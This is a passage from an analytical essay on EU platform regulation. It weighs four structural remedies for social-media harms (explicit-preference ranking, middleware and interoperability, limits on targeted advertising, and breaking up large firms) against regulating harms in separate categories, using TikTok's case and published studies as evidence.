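The finding has not yet forced TikTok to change anything. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts it as the fifth preliminary finding against the company and notes that none has had far-reaching consequences. Dittmer blames the design of the law, under which companies write their own assessments and regulators must prove them inadequate without clear standards. She would set binding design standards and make companies show that they meet them. That seems right for something as simple as making a button match its label, but such a standard would be much harder to write for civic discourse.

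### Four structural remedies

Structural remedies change how platforms work or make money instead of targeting one kind of content, but each leaves part of the present system in place.

| Remedy | What would change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by explicit preferences | The signals that order the feed | Income from attention |
| Middleware and interoperability | Who orders the feed; the cost of leaving a platform | People's own tastes |
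| Limits on targeted advertising | The data that advertisers can use | Income from attention, since untargeted adverts also need viewers |
| Breaking up large firms | How many people one company's decisions affect | Each new company's reasons to keep users watching |

Ranking by explicit preferences has the most direct evidence, from Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter. Feeds based on what users said they wanted contained less anger than Twitter's own, but mainly because they included fewer posts from the other political side. Nobody has published a comparable test for short videos and mental health. Stated preferences may also be a poor guide for the people the Commission is most worried about, since a girl with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more dieting videos.

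People also rarely state their preferences. Chapman and Steinberg found that often fewer than 2% of minors had adopted safety tools such as break reminders and parental controls. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on an optional break reminder. A platform that waits for users to find its settings will know very little about what they want. It would have to ask them regularly, for instance with a one-question survey between videos, and accept that some would find this annoying.

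Middleware is software from another company that filters or orders a platform's feed. The closest evidence of its effects comes from browser extensions that researchers used on X, Facebook and Reddit, which reduced dislike of the other party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Those participants had joined a study, but when people choose for themselves, those who enjoy political anger might pick a feed with more of it, and most people might not choose any middleware.

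Interoperability lets users of one service follow and message users of another, as email does. In theory it is the best remedy for the American students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else did, since they could leave without losing touch with their friends. No experiment has tested this on a large social network. Interoperability would also send data about those friends to other companies, and Cambridge Analytica got much of its data through an app that collected information about its users' Facebook friends.

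Privacy is a stronger reason to limit targeted advertising than any of the six harms. EU law already forbids platforms to target adverts at minors by profiling them. Removing political adverts from people's feeds for six weeks in 2020 had no measurable effect on polarisation. Limits on targeting might make it harder for someone with a false story to find the people most likely to believe it, but nobody has measured by how much. They could also backfire, because if each advert earns less, a company has to show more of them and needs more of its users' time to do so.

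Breaking up large firms would limit how many people one company's bad decision affects, but more competition would not necessarily make feeds calmer, as Instagram's response to TikTok showed. Smaller companies might also struggle to pay for moderators in less common languages. In November 2025, a US federal judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

None of the four has been shown to reduce several of the harms together, which is what a structural remedy is supposed to do.

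### The case for separate categories

A regulator can measure a narrowly defined harm. The Commission's case against TikTok is easier to follow than most discussions of systemic risk because it concerns a particular pattern of videos and a particular effect on viewers. An inspector could check whether the share of dieting videos in a feed like Lena's had fallen from 60% to 10%. Dittmer describes TikTok's business model as exploiting people's attention and vulnerabilities, and nobody could check in the same way whether that had stopped.

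There has been less progress on broad categories of risk. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, an analysis by two European democracy groups, found no substantive change between companies' first and second reports in how they dealt with risks to civic discourse and elections. This is to be expected when a law names a risk that nobody has defined. For this reason, some participants in the workshop that Jóźwiak describes wanted narrower benchmarks for companies' risk assessments. Many others preferred to keep the concept open, fearing that an early definition would limit what the law could achieve. But scholars there noted that fines over contested risks would be difficult to defend in court with the data now available.

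Some harms also need their own remedies, whatever their cause. A correction helps with a false rumour but not with intimate images posted by a former partner, which need to be taken down within hours. Limits on messages from strangers make grooming harder, and a short delay before users can extend a time limit helps with compulsive use. A new ranking formula would do nothing about grooming by private message or a private group planning an attack.

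Structural diagnoses can be as vague as the headings they are meant to replace. "The business model" may refer to advertising, engagement ranking, data collection or sheer size, and each needs a different remedy. Advertising, for example, does not explain why Netflix used autoplay before it sold adverts. Unless a critic specifies which part is at fault, it is unclear what evidence would prove the diagnosis wrong.

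With separate categories, companies are still tempted to count whatever is easiest. TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords. The number is precise and belongs to the right category, but it doesn't show whether the filters changed what those people saw. Measurement helps only if companies measure outcomes, and, as Chapman and Steinberg argue, the lawsuits show that they can.

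Regulators could keep the categories and still test each design change against several of them at once. When researchers tried a chronological feed on Facebook in 2020, it reduced incivility but increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources. An official responsible only for abusive language would therefore have disagreed with one responsible only for misinformation about whether to recommend it.
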